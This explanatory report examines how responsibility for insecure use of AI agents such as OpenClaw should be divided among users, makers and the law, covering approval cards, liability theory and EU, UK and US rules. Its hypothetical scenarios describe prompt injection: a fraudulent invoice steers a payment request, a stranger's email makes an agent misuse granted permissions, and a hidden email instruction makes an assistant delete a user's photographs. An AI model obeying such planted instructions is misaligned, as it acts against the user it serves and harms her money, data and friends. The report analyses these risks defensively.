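|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 307, all of them unwanted sharing | 0 |
| Predict every answer | 149, including 47 cases of unwanted sharing | 0 |
| Predict only with high confidence | About 15 | 741 |

The version that predicts Nora's answers only when confidence is high makes few mistakes, but she still has to answer nearly three-quarters of the questions herself. Wu and colleagues suggest different confidence thresholds for different users or subjects. A product could then predict her answers about music but not about her bank details.

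Without any of the user's past decisions, the predictor was right only 66.9% of the time, slightly less often than a system that shared everything. Adding the user's decisions from one to four earlier queries raised its accuracy to 77.7%. New users would therefore get the least reliable predictions when they had the least experience checking them.

The test was also easier than real use. The researchers counted only "always share" and "never share" answers, about 45% of participants' choices on average. They left out the answers from people who wanted to be asked again, which probably included many of the difficult cases. Participants also weren't sharing real data. Because the predictor learns from people's choices, it can learn to repeat their oversharing.

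### Comparing designs with simulated users

Brigham and colleagues built Janus to let researchers compare different ways of involving users in permission decisions. It combines an agent that can run with different permission assistants and a program that tests the assistants automatically. They tested six assistants in three scenarios, with three kinds of simulated users answering the permission questions.

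The researchers concluded that user input could significantly improve privacy and security, that AI support could reduce the mental work of deciding, and that designers have to allow for users who tire of permission requests. No design did best in every situation. One assistant turned a single decision into a broader rule, and Yan points out that the results showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one.

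These findings support choosing a design for each kind of setting. They are weaker evidence about people's mental effort, because a simulated user doesn't get tired and has no friends or savings to protect. Simulation is a cheap way to find designs that fail, but only tests with people can show whether the remaining ones suit someone like Nora. The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Franziska Roesner is an author of Janus, Wu and colleagues' study, and the survey by Michael and Roesner, according to UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems*.

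### An add-on that configures OpenClaw

Zheng and colleagues' add-on, which automates some of OpenClaw's security settings, accompanies a one-page card with seven precautions:

- run OpenClaw from a standard user account rather than an administrator's
- install add-ons only from the official store and scan them
- use a sandbox for browsing
- make backups and require confirmation before risky actions
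- keep passwords and access keys out of the chat
- prepay for the model
- back up before updates and read the release notes

The researchers say that each precaution is a single action that requires no specialised security knowledge. That is fair for prepaying, since Nora can choose a budget. The claim is less convincing for access keys, which the card tells users to keep in environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to programs). The guide also tells users to restrict OpenClaw's management page to their own computer. This matters because a journalist found hundreds of these pages open to the internet, exposing access keys and other secrets. But no ordinary user benefits from an exposed page, so this restriction should be the default.

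Automating these steps is therefore a good idea, but it would be better if OpenClaw shipped with them in place, because someone who doesn't know that the software is unsafe has no reason to look for an add-on. Zheng and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether people adopt the precautions and whether the precautions protect them. There is no evidence yet that ordinary users can install the add-on, understand what it changed and notice what it didn't cover.

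### Unusual users and paternalism

Edwards and colleagues warn that a rule designed for everybody can end up fitting nobody, because many security decisions depend on the situation. A default that lets an assistant share Nora's address with her relatives would suit her but would be dangerous for someone hiding from a violent brother. Predicting users' choices may not solve this, because the people who most need personal settings may get the worst predictions. Wu and colleagues' predictor averaged only 69.7% accuracy for the fifth of users it served worst, and 49.0% for one user whose choices differed sharply between subjects.

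Makers can partly answer this objection by choosing the defaults that do the least harm when they don't suit a user. A prompt before the software shares an address delays most people by a few seconds and could save someone's life. A product could also ask during setup whether there is anyone who must never learn where the user lives. Most people would say no. If a user said yes, the software would have to enforce that answer everywhere and hide it from anyone else with access to the account.

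Another objection is that removing choices treats adults like children. The people who remove them may also put their own interests first. Edwards and colleagues note that automated security reflects the values of whoever sets the policy, and cite a Canadian telecommunications company that blocked its subscribers from a union's website. An AI company could similarly call a limit a safety measure when its main effect is to stop customers from connecting a competitor's service.

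Many of the limits discussed here restrict only the assistant, so Nora can still send a login code or spend €500 herself. Limits that stop the assistant from leaking her friends' secrets aren't paternalistic towards her, because they aren't for her benefit. And she loses little control when a maker removes a network setting she couldn't have understood. The first argument is weaker for some users, such as a blind person who may depend on the assistant to make payments. None of these arguments justifies a limit that the maker hides or won't explain.

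Edwards and colleagues also want users to be able to override automated security when it doesn't fit. They warn that the better a system shields people from decisions, the less prepared they are when they suddenly have to make one. An override should therefore explain what will change, in terms of the user's task.

A delay can reconcile this with limits that nobody can lift with a click, when only the user is at risk. Nora could raise her monthly cap from €300 to €500 whenever she liked, but the new cap would take effect only the next morning. She would keep the final say over her money and have a night to notice if a fraudster had talked her into the change.

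## Arguments about holding users responsible for insecure use

Suppose a fraudster sends Nora a false invoice in her plumber's name. Her assistant reads it and shows her a card that says "Pay Berger Plumbing €180", without the account number. She clicks "Allow", and the money goes to the fraudster. Whether she is responsible depends on which of four meanings of "responsible" applies.

Calling the user responsible could mean that she caused the loss. Her click was one cause, along with the fraudster's email, the model's mistake and the design of the card. *Acting with AI* (2026) contrasts a user who asks a model to draft an email, then decides whether to send it, with one who tells an agent to book the cheapest flight to a conference. The chain of causes in the email case is short and easy to follow. The agent may compare airlines, enter payment details and complete the booking by itself,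 so neither the user nor the developer may be able to tell which step went wrong.

Saying that a user is responsible for insecure use could mean that she is to blame, which requires that she did something wrong and has no good excuse. A postman who delivers a letter bomb helps to cause the explosion, but nobody blames him.

It could mean that Nora had a duty to take care. A duty applies before anything goes wrong, so if she had a duty to check the invoice and didn't, she failed in it even if the invoice was genuine.

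Holding a user responsible could also mean that she has to pay. People sometimes have to pay without being to blame. *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents* (Posner, 2005) discusses an example from the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, in which a man born hasty and awkward has to pay even for accidents he can't avoid. People who are to blame also sometimes don't have to pay in full. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) notes that US banking rules limited customers' losses from unauthorised transfers even if they had carelessly written their PIN on the card.

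### The argument for user responsibility

The usual argument for holding users responsible has three premises about the user and one about fairness:

1. She chose the tool and the setting.
2. The maker warned her of the risk.
3. She could have chosen otherwise at reasonable cost.
4. People who knowingly take a risk they could reasonably have avoided should answer for the result.

An older Cato Institute article on product liability describes a similar view in traditional American law. Someone who deliberately took a known risk, or one that was obvious to a person in their position, bore the loss alone. A buyer could recover damages if a Coke bottle exploded as he opened it, but not if he had mishandled it.

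The premise about fairness is plausible as long as the risk falls on the user herself, but the premises about choice, warning and cost are often false for ordinary users.

### Whether she chose the setting

When a user has never opened the settings page, the maker has chosen their settings and may since have changed them, as Anthropic did when it made automatic review the default in most of its apps. A user who knows what the default does and leaves it alone has made a choice, but few ordinary users know what it does.

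The premise that users choose the risk is only partly true when permissions are bundled. If Nora wants her assistant to search her email and can only grant searching and sending together, her click shows that she prefers both to neither, but not that she accepts the risk of sending. The objection that she could have gone without the assistant has some force if she wanted it only for convenience, but much less if her employer expects her to use it or every competing product has the same bundle.

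Giving users a choice can also shift a task onto them. Adams and Sasse (1999), in *Users Are Not the Enemy*, studied two organisations that had stopped generating passwords for their staff and let them create their own. This made employees responsible for the strength of their passwords, but the organisations rarely told them the known rules for creating strong ones.

### When a warning informs

A warning informs a user if it changes what she should believe about the action in front of her. Suppose 5 of an assistant's 1,000 approval requests are dangerous. If every request carries the warning "This action may be risky", a request with the warning has a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, the same as if there were no warnings. If the product puts the warning on only 50 requests, including 4 of the 5 dangerous ones, the chance is 8% for a request with the warning and about 0.1% for one without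 it. Putting the warning on every request may help the product's maker in a dispute, but it gives the user no reason to stop at one request rather than another.

Herley's extreme example was certificate errors, the browser warnings that appear when a website can't properly prove its identity. They mostly came from legitimate sites with expired or mismatched certificates, while fraudulent sites usually avoided certificates. He knew of no evidence that such a warning had ever saved a user from harm. People who clicked through the warnings had therefore drawn a sensible conclusion from experience.

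The warnings may still have deterred attacks that users never saw, since fraudsters avoided certificates partly to keep from triggering a warning. But a warning can deter criminals without informing the user who reads it, and only an informative warning supports the claim that she knowingly took a risk.

Herley counted 51 security tips for ordinary users from one US government agency, each leading to at least a page of text. A maker that publishes this much advice can nearly always find something in it that the user ignored.

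### Whether she could have done otherwise

Philosophers often say that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they can't do. The card didn't show the account number, so Nora couldn't compare it with the one on last year's invoice, and therefore had no duty to do so at that point.

Agents often act in ways that a user can't supervise. Kolt (2026) argues that monitoring may not work well for agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale. Akhond and colleagues quote an OpenClaw user whose agent got stuck in a loop overnight and used about two million tokens in six hours. The user was asleep and couldn't have stopped it, but could perhaps have set a spending limit beforehand.

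Adams and Sasse give the best-known evidence that insecure behaviour can come from inability rather than carelessness. They collected 139 questionnaires, about half from employees of a technology company, and interviewed 30 people there and at a construction company. Half of the questionnaire respondents said they wrote their passwords down, and the other half left the question blank. One employee said he wrote his down because he had to change it every month. Another thought a stranger would be unlikely to guess his wife's maiden name, which appalled the security department. Adams and Sasse concluded that organisations had given users "a skilled design job" without adequate training or feedback.

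The study also found that most users were security-conscious when they saw a need for it. At the construction company, where the threats were easy to see, people took exemplary care of their own passwords. The study relied on self-reports, and it covered office passwords rather than an agent's permissions. Its conclusion about skill is more likely to hold for guardrails, because writing a correct rule is harder than inventing a good password.

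Being unable to prevent harm doesn't always excuse a person. We still blame a drunk driver who can't brake in time, because he chose to drink and drive. Similarly, a user who can't configure an agent safely may be able to leave it disconnected from her bank. She then has a duty not to connect it, but only if she has reason to know that she can't configure it safely.

The principle also doesn't directly cover payment. In Holmes's example, an awkward man has to pay for the harm he causes even though he couldn't have been more careful, because his neighbours shouldn't have to bear the cost of his awkwardness.

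### What care costs

A user may be able to take a precaution and still have good reason not to. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, compared the time that security advice takes with the harm it could prevent. He used an estimate that phishing (tricking people into entering their passwords on false websites) caught 0.37% of users a year, and assumed that each victim spent 10 hours sorting out the damage. The average loss per user was:

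0.0037 × 10 × 60 = 2.22 minutes a year

If everyone spent one minute a day checking web addresses, each person would spend 365 minutes a year, about 164 times the average time lost to phishing. The advice would therefore take more time than it saved even if it prevented every attack. Herley put direct phishing losses in the United States at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million online adults. That was less than three minutes' work at the minimum wage, and banks seemed to cover most of the losses.

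He concludes more generally that following advice is worthwhile only if it costs less than Δp × H, where Δp is how much the advice lowers the chance of harm and H is what the harm would cost.

The same calculation applies to whether Nora should read every approval card. Suppose 1% of users approve something harmful each year, and each loses €2,000 and 10 hours. If an hour is worth €15, the average loss per user is 0.01 × (€2,000 + €150) = €21.50 a year, or 86 minutes of their time.

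| Cards shown | Time to read them, at half a minute each | Is careful reading worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| 60 a week | 26 hours a year | No, it costs about 18 times the loss |
| 2 a month | 12 minutes a year | Yes, if it prevents at least 14% of the loss |

Nora can reasonably skim the cards if she gets 60 a week, but skimming is careless if she gets two a month. The maker decides how many cards she sees, so it also affects how much care anyone can fairly demand of her.

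Herley's calculation is less decisive than the factor of 164 suggests. He assumes that checking addresses takes a minute a day, but someone who checks only before banking would spend far less time. Phishing may also have been rare partly because some people followed the advice. A few victims lose far more than the average, and a user with more to lose should take more care. Herley says that much security advice is beneficial and that he is not encouraging users to ignore it. He also concedes that nobody knew how often most attacks succeeded. His method still correctly places the burden of proof on anyone who says Nora should have taken a precaution. They have to count the time and effort it would have taken her on all the days when nothing was wrong.

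### Reasons to make users answer

Herley counts harm to users and banks, but an agent can also harm people who never agreed to its use. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, describes an approach to liability that considers how much risk people impose on each other and whether they have an excuse. If Nora's assistant can read a friend's account of getting divorced, Nora exposes the friend to a risk that the friend doesn't impose on her. Nora may have an excuse if the assistant leaks the account, but the friend has a stronger complaint than Nora would have about losing her own money.

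*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Schäfer and Schönenberger, 1998) explains that people who gain from a risky activity also tend to do too much of it when others bear the losses. Its numerical example also works for agents. Suppose running an agent is worth €100 a month to its owner. He spends €80 on all the precautions anyone could reasonably expect, and the agent still causes other people €30 in harm on average. If he pays for harm only when he has been careless, he gains €20 by running it, while he and the people harmed lose €10 overall. If he has to pay for all the harm, he will stop. This is an argument for making even careful users pay for harm to others.

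Users may also become careless if someone else always covers their losses. In Schäfer and Schönenberger's model, a victim who receives full compensation whatever she does has no reason to take care. Adams and Sasse met an employee who used colleagues' passwords for certain transactions so that those colleagues would be blamed for any problems. Posner cites research suggesting that compensation for workplace injuries may have raised the injury rate by making workers less careful, although he considers its overall effect unclear.

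This worry is weaker for losses that money can't repair. Nobody can compensate Nora fully for losing the last photographs of her grandmother, so she has a reason to protect them even if the maker always pays. For financial losses, Schäfer and Schönenberger describe a rule that keeps both sides careful. The party that caused the harm pays, unless the victim failed to take reasonable care. If this rule were applied to agents, the maker would pay by default, but a user who ignored an easy precaution would lose some or all of her claim.

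Some precautions also depend on the user, because only she knows, for example, which folder holds the only copy of her tax records.

### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should mainly aim to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them, and should therefore make the "cheapest cost avoider" pay. This is whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, and Schäfer and Schönenberger explain that it may be the injurer, the victim or somebody else. In theory, the parties could agree beforehand on who should take precautions, but millions of users can't negotiate with every company and stranger their agents might affect.

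The answer depends on the danger. The figures here are invented and value an hour of a user's time at €15:

| Danger | Cost if the maker prevents it | Cost if a million users prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's management page is open to the internet | €50,000 to change the default | €5 million, at 20 minutes each |
| The assistant writes to a relative the user has fallen out with | Very high, because the maker doesn't know who that is | About €42,000, at 10 seconds each |

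The maker should be responsible for the open page, and the user for failing to name the relative if the product asked her. The user can prevent the harm with the least effort when the precaution is quick and depends on something only she knows. These are also the cases in which it is reasonable to leave a setting to her.

Professional users are more likely to be the cheapest avoiders. The Cato Institute argues that a securities firm using a general AI model is better placed than the developer to prevent breaches of securities law, because the firm can have a dedicated compliance team. An article in Lawfare argues that the developer of an agent is generally the cheapest avoider, since it controls the training data, design and safeguards, and can spread the cost through its prices. These positions are compatible, because a compliance team has knowledge and time that Nora lacks. Logue's *Enterprise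 Liability for (Some) AI* also distinguishes between uses. It proposes a compensation scheme, modelled on workers' compensation, for some physical harm from AI, but reaches a different conclusion for financial and legal AI.

Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, objects that the test picks the wrong person in AI cases. The doctor, driver or loan officer closest to the harm looks like the cheapest avoider but has little control over the risks built into the system. Segal would place liability on whoever can best observe, evaluate and govern those risks. Nora's approval card shows why this mistake is easy to make. Refusing one payment takes her a single click, so she seems to be the cheapest avoider. But she couldn't know in advance which card to refuse, so preventing the harm also means reading all the others. Once we count that effort, Calabresi's test often points to the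 maker too. Segal's objection is therefore stronger against careless uses of the test than against the test itself.

A harder objection is that the test can be unfair to people who don't benefit from the agent. Nora's friend could perhaps have prevented the leak most easily, by never mentioning her divorce in an email. Few people would conclude that she should bear the loss, because she was using email normally and got nothing from the assistant. The test helps choose between the people who benefit from an agent, but a separate principle is needed to protect everyone else.

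Posner admires Calabresi's book but criticises it for dismissing fault-based liability without studying how it works in practice. He points to later research finding that such liability reduced accidents. Asking who was careless may therefore still be useful, even if there is a case for making whoever could have avoided the harm most cheaply pay for it.

### Security in the product or in advice

Researchers who study OpenClaw mostly want to build security into the product. In *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, Li, Li and Li (2026) call agents like OpenClaw "insecure by default" because they combine untrusted content, independent action, add-ons and access to files and passwords. Li, Li and Li treat this as an engineering problem for agent developers and propose a framework, which they haven't yet tested.

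Akhond and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from suggestions they collected on Reddit. They argue that users keep recommending the same precautions because the software's own safeguards are missing or weak, and that makers should build these protections in and turn them on by default. The suggestions alone can't prove this, since people also exchange advice about well-designed products. But the researchers also describe repairs to OpenClaw itself. After a report that users had trouble checking actions before they happened, the developers added a screen that shows pending actions and requires explicit approval. Such a change reaches everyone who updates the software, including people who never read Reddit.

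The same paper ends by advising users to restrict the agent's permissions, keep it off the public internet, isolate it, limit its access to passwords and review risky actions. People who already use an unsafe product need this advice now, but good advice doesn't automatically create a duty to follow it. Nora would be wise to follow it, but it may still be unfair to make her bear a loss because she didn't understand how to isolate an agent.

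Adams and Sasse want security departments to explain threats to users and design systems around users' work. Herley is more doubtful about educating users and thinks security experts have the greatest need to learn about risks. He recommends dropping outdated advice, ranking the rest by importance and aiming it at the people most at risk. For AI agents, this favours giving users a few instructions at the moment of danger rather than a long safety guide.

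### An ordinary user clicks "Allow"

Nora's click helped cause the €180 loss, but she is hardly to blame for it. Although she chose to use the assistant, the card left out the one detail that could have revealed the fraud. Approving a card that looks normal is also ordinary use of the product, like opening the Coke bottle. Volunteers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues approved more than half of the unsafe requests when the card was this short, so a mistake like hers is poor evidence of carelessness.

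The answer changes if the card shows the message "This is not the account you paid last time" and Nora rarely sees such messages. She can then easily check by phoning the plumber. If she clicks "Allow" without reading the message, she has failed in a reasonable duty and should bear at least part of the loss.

With the original card, the maker should pay if nobody can recover the money from the fraudster, because the maker could have displayed or checked the account number for all its customers at once. Nora could still pay a small fixed share, say €20, which would give her a reason to stay alert without ruining her. If the assistant had sent her friend's secret to the wrong person, Nora would owe her friend an apology and help limiting the damage, but the maker should still be responsible for the harm its misleading card caused.

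### A developer switches off all checks

Developers who turn on a mode that skips every permission prompt have made a real choice. They usually have alternatives, such as a sandbox or automatic review, and they understand that commands can delete files. They may still be wrong about which protections remain, for instance if they assume that a built-in sandbox restricts everything.

Whether a developer is careless to run an agent without a sandbox depends on what the agent can reach. Under a test that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, a person is negligent if he skips a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of that harm. Suppose setting up a sandbox takes the developer two hours, worth €120, and skipping it leaves a 1% chance that the agent will destroy a customer database that would cost €50,000 to restore. The expected loss is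 €500, so he should set up the sandbox. If the agent runs on a spare machine that holds only copies, and the worst loss is €100, the same 1% chance gives an expected loss of €1, and he can reasonably skip it.

The argument for user responsibility is therefore strong in the case of the developer with the live database. He or his company should compensate the customers. The company deserves much of the blame if its deadlines left him no time to answer prompts or set up a sandbox. The maker should be held responsible if a protection it promised, such as a sandbox, failed to work, because the developer accepted only the risk of working without prompts.

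### A hobbyist exposes an agent to the internet

A hobbyist might install OpenClaw at home by following an online guide and end up with a management page that is reachable from the internet. According to a Reddit post that Akhond and colleagues quote, exposed pages like this have leaked chats and access keys. The chats may include messages from the hobbyist's friends, and an attacker who takes over the agent could use it against strangers.

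If the page was open by default, the hobbyist didn't choose to expose it and may not have known it existed. The software's maintainers could have prevented this most easily. If the page was closed by default and he opened it to reach the agent from his phone, despite being warned that anyone on the internet could try to connect, the responsibility is mostly his, because he could have left it closed even if he didn't know how to secure a public page.

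If the hobbyist followed an online guide that told him to open the page and didn't mention the danger, the guide's author shares the blame, and the hobbyist has a partial excuse. But he took on an administrator's work for his own benefit, and his friends didn't. He should bear the loss rather than them, even if he made an honest mistake.

A user held responsible for a leak may be unable to pay. Schäfer and Schönenberger point out that people take too little care when the harm they could cause exceeds what they own, because they can't lose more than they have. The volunteers behind a free program may have no money either, and unlike a company, they can't spread the cost across customers through the price. A page that is closed by default therefore protects the friends whose messages could leak better than a claim against people who can't pay.

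## How contracts and law divide responsibility

Nora and her friends can claim compensation only if a contract or a law entitles them to it. Contracts mostly leave losses with the user. The law protects ordinary users more, but each law covers only certain kinds of loss, and no law covers some losses.

### What makers ask of users

OpenClaw's security guide calls the agent both a product and an experiment, and tells users that no setup is perfectly secure. Users must decide who can talk to the agent, where it may act and what it can access. By default, it runs commands on the user's computer without asking. The developers call this a deliberate choice for a single trusted user, not a vulnerability in itself. They usually close reports of prompt injection without action unless the attacker got past another protection, such as a login check or a sandbox. So if a stranger's email makes the agent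 misuse a permission its owner granted, the developers may not treat that as a software fault.

The guide includes a stricter settings file, described in its heading as a hardened setup in 60 seconds. Users can paste the file in that time, but they can't learn what a setting such as "dmScope: per-channel-peer" does. A separate command checks for common mistakes and fixes a few of them. OpenClaw's security programme warns that an agent "done wrong" is a liability, and the person who installs the agent has to do most of the work of securing it.

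Business software comes with similar conditions. AWS says the protections in Amazon Quick, which include screening for harmful content and prompt attacks, "do not replace your responsibility" to configure access, permissions, agents, flows and data sources. It is fair to ask this of a company with an administrator, but not of Nora.

UiPath, which makes an office agent called Delegate, tells individual users as well as administrators to start in a cautious mode, turn off tools they don't need, protect tax and medical documents, and review permissions after adding new skills. Some of this protection is on by default, since Delegate asks before it changes files, clicks in other programs or runs commands. UiPath also recommends blocking banking and payment sites. One click on "Banking" adds 54 known sites to the blocked list, so a user only has to check whether her own bank is among them.

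Following such instructions doesn't entitle anyone to compensation. OpenClaw's open-source licence supplies the software "as is" and disclaims liability. The OpenAI terms of use that took effect in December 2024 capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, even if an agent had cost them thousands. Consumer law in the EU and UK can make such a cap unenforceable if it is unfair, and OpenAI has separate terms for Europe. The industry's best-known promise to cover customers' losses, OpenAI's "Copyright Shield" of 2023, applies to copyright claims against business customers and developers, not to losses from an agent that pays the wrong person.

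### Who has duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives duties to "providers", who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and to "deployers". The current text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, defines a deployer as a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. Nora is not a deployer when her AI assistant pays the plumber for work on her home. If she also runs a translation business and has the assistant invoice her clients, she is a deployer for that task, even though the software and settings are the same.

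As a private user, Nora has none of a deployer's duties under the Act. Her friend could still bring a claim against her under other laws. The Act also gives Nora no right to compensation if her assistant harms her.

Even for professional users, the main duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces these duties. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, stop using it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and stay aware of their tendency to trust the output too much. Oversight by an untrained employee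 who routinely clicks "Allow" would probably not meet this standard.

An email assistant isn't normally high-risk, but a business can make it so. If a company uses a general assistant to rank job applicants, it may have changed the system's intended purpose and taken on the provider's duties. The original provider must then supply documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly stated that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A small firm that missed that statement could end up with duties it cannot perform alone.

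None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU amended the Act through its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the most consequential change was postponing these duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

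The Omnibus also weakened the duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Under the European Union's new wording, they have to take measures that help staff develop that understanding, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers said the strict duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. Both versions cover staff and others who operate a system on an organisation's behalf, and neither requires a maker to teach its customers what a permission does.

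The amended Act makes the provider responsible for guardrails against one kind of content. From 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, new prohibitions apply to AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider can break the ban without intending such use if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The European Union's explanatory text lists content filters and runtime guardrails among the possible safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using the system to produce such content on purpose, so accidental output doesn't count. A provider would be unlikely to meet its duty with a filter that users had to find and switch on.

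### What the Product Liability Directive covers

Other laws cover compensation. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, manufacturers must pay for certain damage from defective products even if they weren't careless. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed that date from 9 December. Older products remain under a 1985 directive.

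The starting date is hard to apply to an assistant that launched in 2025 and has changed every week since. The recitals of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which explain the lawmakers' reasons, help a little. Under them, a software update that substantially modifies a product counts as making it available at the time of the update. Fixing a bug would not be a substantial modification, but giving a read-only assistant the ability to send email might be, because it creates a new risk.

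Suppose the new rules apply, and Nora's assistant deletes the last photographs of her grandmother after reading a hidden instruction in an email. Nora would have to meet several conditions before the maker owed her anything.

**The software has to be a product.** The directive covers software, including AI systems that run in the cloud. It excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Volunteers who publish an agent would usually be exempt, but a company that built the same agent into a paid service would be liable for its defects. Supplying software in exchange for personal data can also count as commercial, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

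**The product has to be defective**, which means it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. Courts have to consider its reasonably foreseeable use, which includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". The European Union's recitals give the example of someone who loses concentration while operating a machine. A court might treat a user who skims her sixtieth approval card of the week in the same way, though courts have not had time to decide this under the new rules. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so telling users that no setup is perfectly secure would not be a complete defence. The maker also remains liable for defects it introduces through updates, which could include an unsafe new default.

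Nora must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If she presents a plausible claim, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the maker refuses. The court must also presume a defect or causal link if she shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. These rules matter to someone whose only record of events may be a chat history. The maker can try to rebut each presumption.

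**The directive covers only certain kinds of damage.** These are death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The deleted photographs qualify, but if Nora could recover them from a free backup, she would have no financial loss to claim. If she had also used them for work, even occasionally, their loss would not qualify. The directive doesn't cover data leaks, invasions of privacy or purely financial losses unless they result from one of the covered kinds of damage.

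If Nora negligently contributed to the damage, a court may reduce the maker's liability or remove it. The directive's recitals give the example of a person who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented the harm. If a specialist charges €1,000 to recover the photographs and a court puts a quarter of the blame on Nora, she would receive €750. The fraudster's part in the damage would not reduce the maker's liability. Neither would a cap in the terms of service, because the directive doesn't allow contracts to limit these claims.

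The directive gives no formula for dividing fault, so national courts will have to decide whether choosing "always allow" was negligent. A maker that made this the easiest choice, or described it as suitable for everyday use, would have a weaker argument than one that offered a safe default and a clear warning about changing it.

### The United Kingdom and the United States

In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer law. Its guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), explains how the rules apply to businesses that use agents to answer questions, process refunds or recommend products. According to Lewis Silkin's summary of the guidance, *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026), a business is responsible for an agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. Ashurst's *Free agent?* adds that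 the CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover for breaches, whether a person or an agent commits them.

This helps Nora if a shop's agent misleads her about a refund. But the guidance covers businesses and their customers, so it doesn't settle who is responsible when her own assistant goes beyond her instructions. Consumer law also prohibits a maker from misleading her about what the assistant's safety settings do, but she might have trouble proving that a misleading label caused her loss.

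In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the best-known decision on a business's chatbot, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind British or American courts. A consumer's agent that spends her money without permission also raises a different question from the one in *Moffatt*, because she chose the agent and gave it access.

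In a US lawsuit filed in November 2025, Amazon accused Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser can shop for users, of entering customers' Amazon accounts without Amazon's authorisation. The dispute matters to users because an agent may need more than their permission. It isn't about who should bear the loss when an agent buys something its user didn't want.

In that situation, American contract law may favour the seller. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets software form a contract for someone who never reviewed the transaction. If Nora lived in one of those states and her assistant bought a non-refundable ticket, the airline could argue that she had to pay for it. Her claim against the assistant's maker would depend on the terms of service and state law. American courts have disagreed about when software counts as a product.

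US cybersecurity guidance gives software makers more responsibility than their contracts do. *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, published in 2023 by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies, including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, asks makers to take responsibility for their customers' security outcomes and to ship products that are safe by default. It also suggests replacing "hardening guides", which tell customers how to make a product safe, with "loosening guides", which explain the risks of relaxing safe settings. OpenClaw's 60-second settings file is an example of hardening guidance.

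The guidance is voluntary and doesn't entitle anyone to compensation. A lawyer could cite it as evidence of what a careful maker does, but a court wouldn't have to accept it as the legal standard.

### Card payments and self-driving cars

Lawmakers have already divided losses between ordinary people and the companies that run complex systems. Under the EU's payment rules, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to €50 if someone used a lost, stolen or misappropriated card, and can lose the full amount if she was grossly negligent with her card or security details. The bank can't prove her negligence merely by showing that someone used the card correctly.

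Under Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government will authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally, and a company must answer for how each authorised vehicle drives. The person in the driving seat, the "user-in-charge", can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives while it is driving itself, but must still keep it insured and respond to requests to take over. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer pays people injured by a self-driving car and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government has planned to bring the full 2024 scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

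| | Card payment in the EU | Self-driving car in Great Britain | Consumer AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the system first? | Regulators license the payment provider | The government authorises the vehicle | Usually only the maker |
| Who pays the victim first? | The bank | The insurer | It depends on the kind of loss |
| What does the user have to do? | Protect her details and report misuse | Maintain the car and take over when asked | Follow the maker's instructions |
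| When can she lose protection? | After fraud or gross negligence | If she ignores a valid request to take over, for example | It depends on the law that applies |

Both arrangements give users a few duties they can understand, and make an organisation with more money and information responsible for most of the rest. An agent's maker could accept similar terms, such as a €50 cap on a customer's losses from prompt injection. The comparison with payment cards works best for financial losses, because a refund restores lost money but can't make a friend's leaked secret private again.

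Card law also depends on whether the customer authorised a payment. A payment made by an agent may be only partly authorised. Nora authorised her assistant to pay the plumber, but not to pay a fraudster who used his name. A bank sees the payment and can compare it with millions of others, while no single company sees everything an agent does across email, files and shops. If Nora runs the agent herself, there may be no company in the bank's position.

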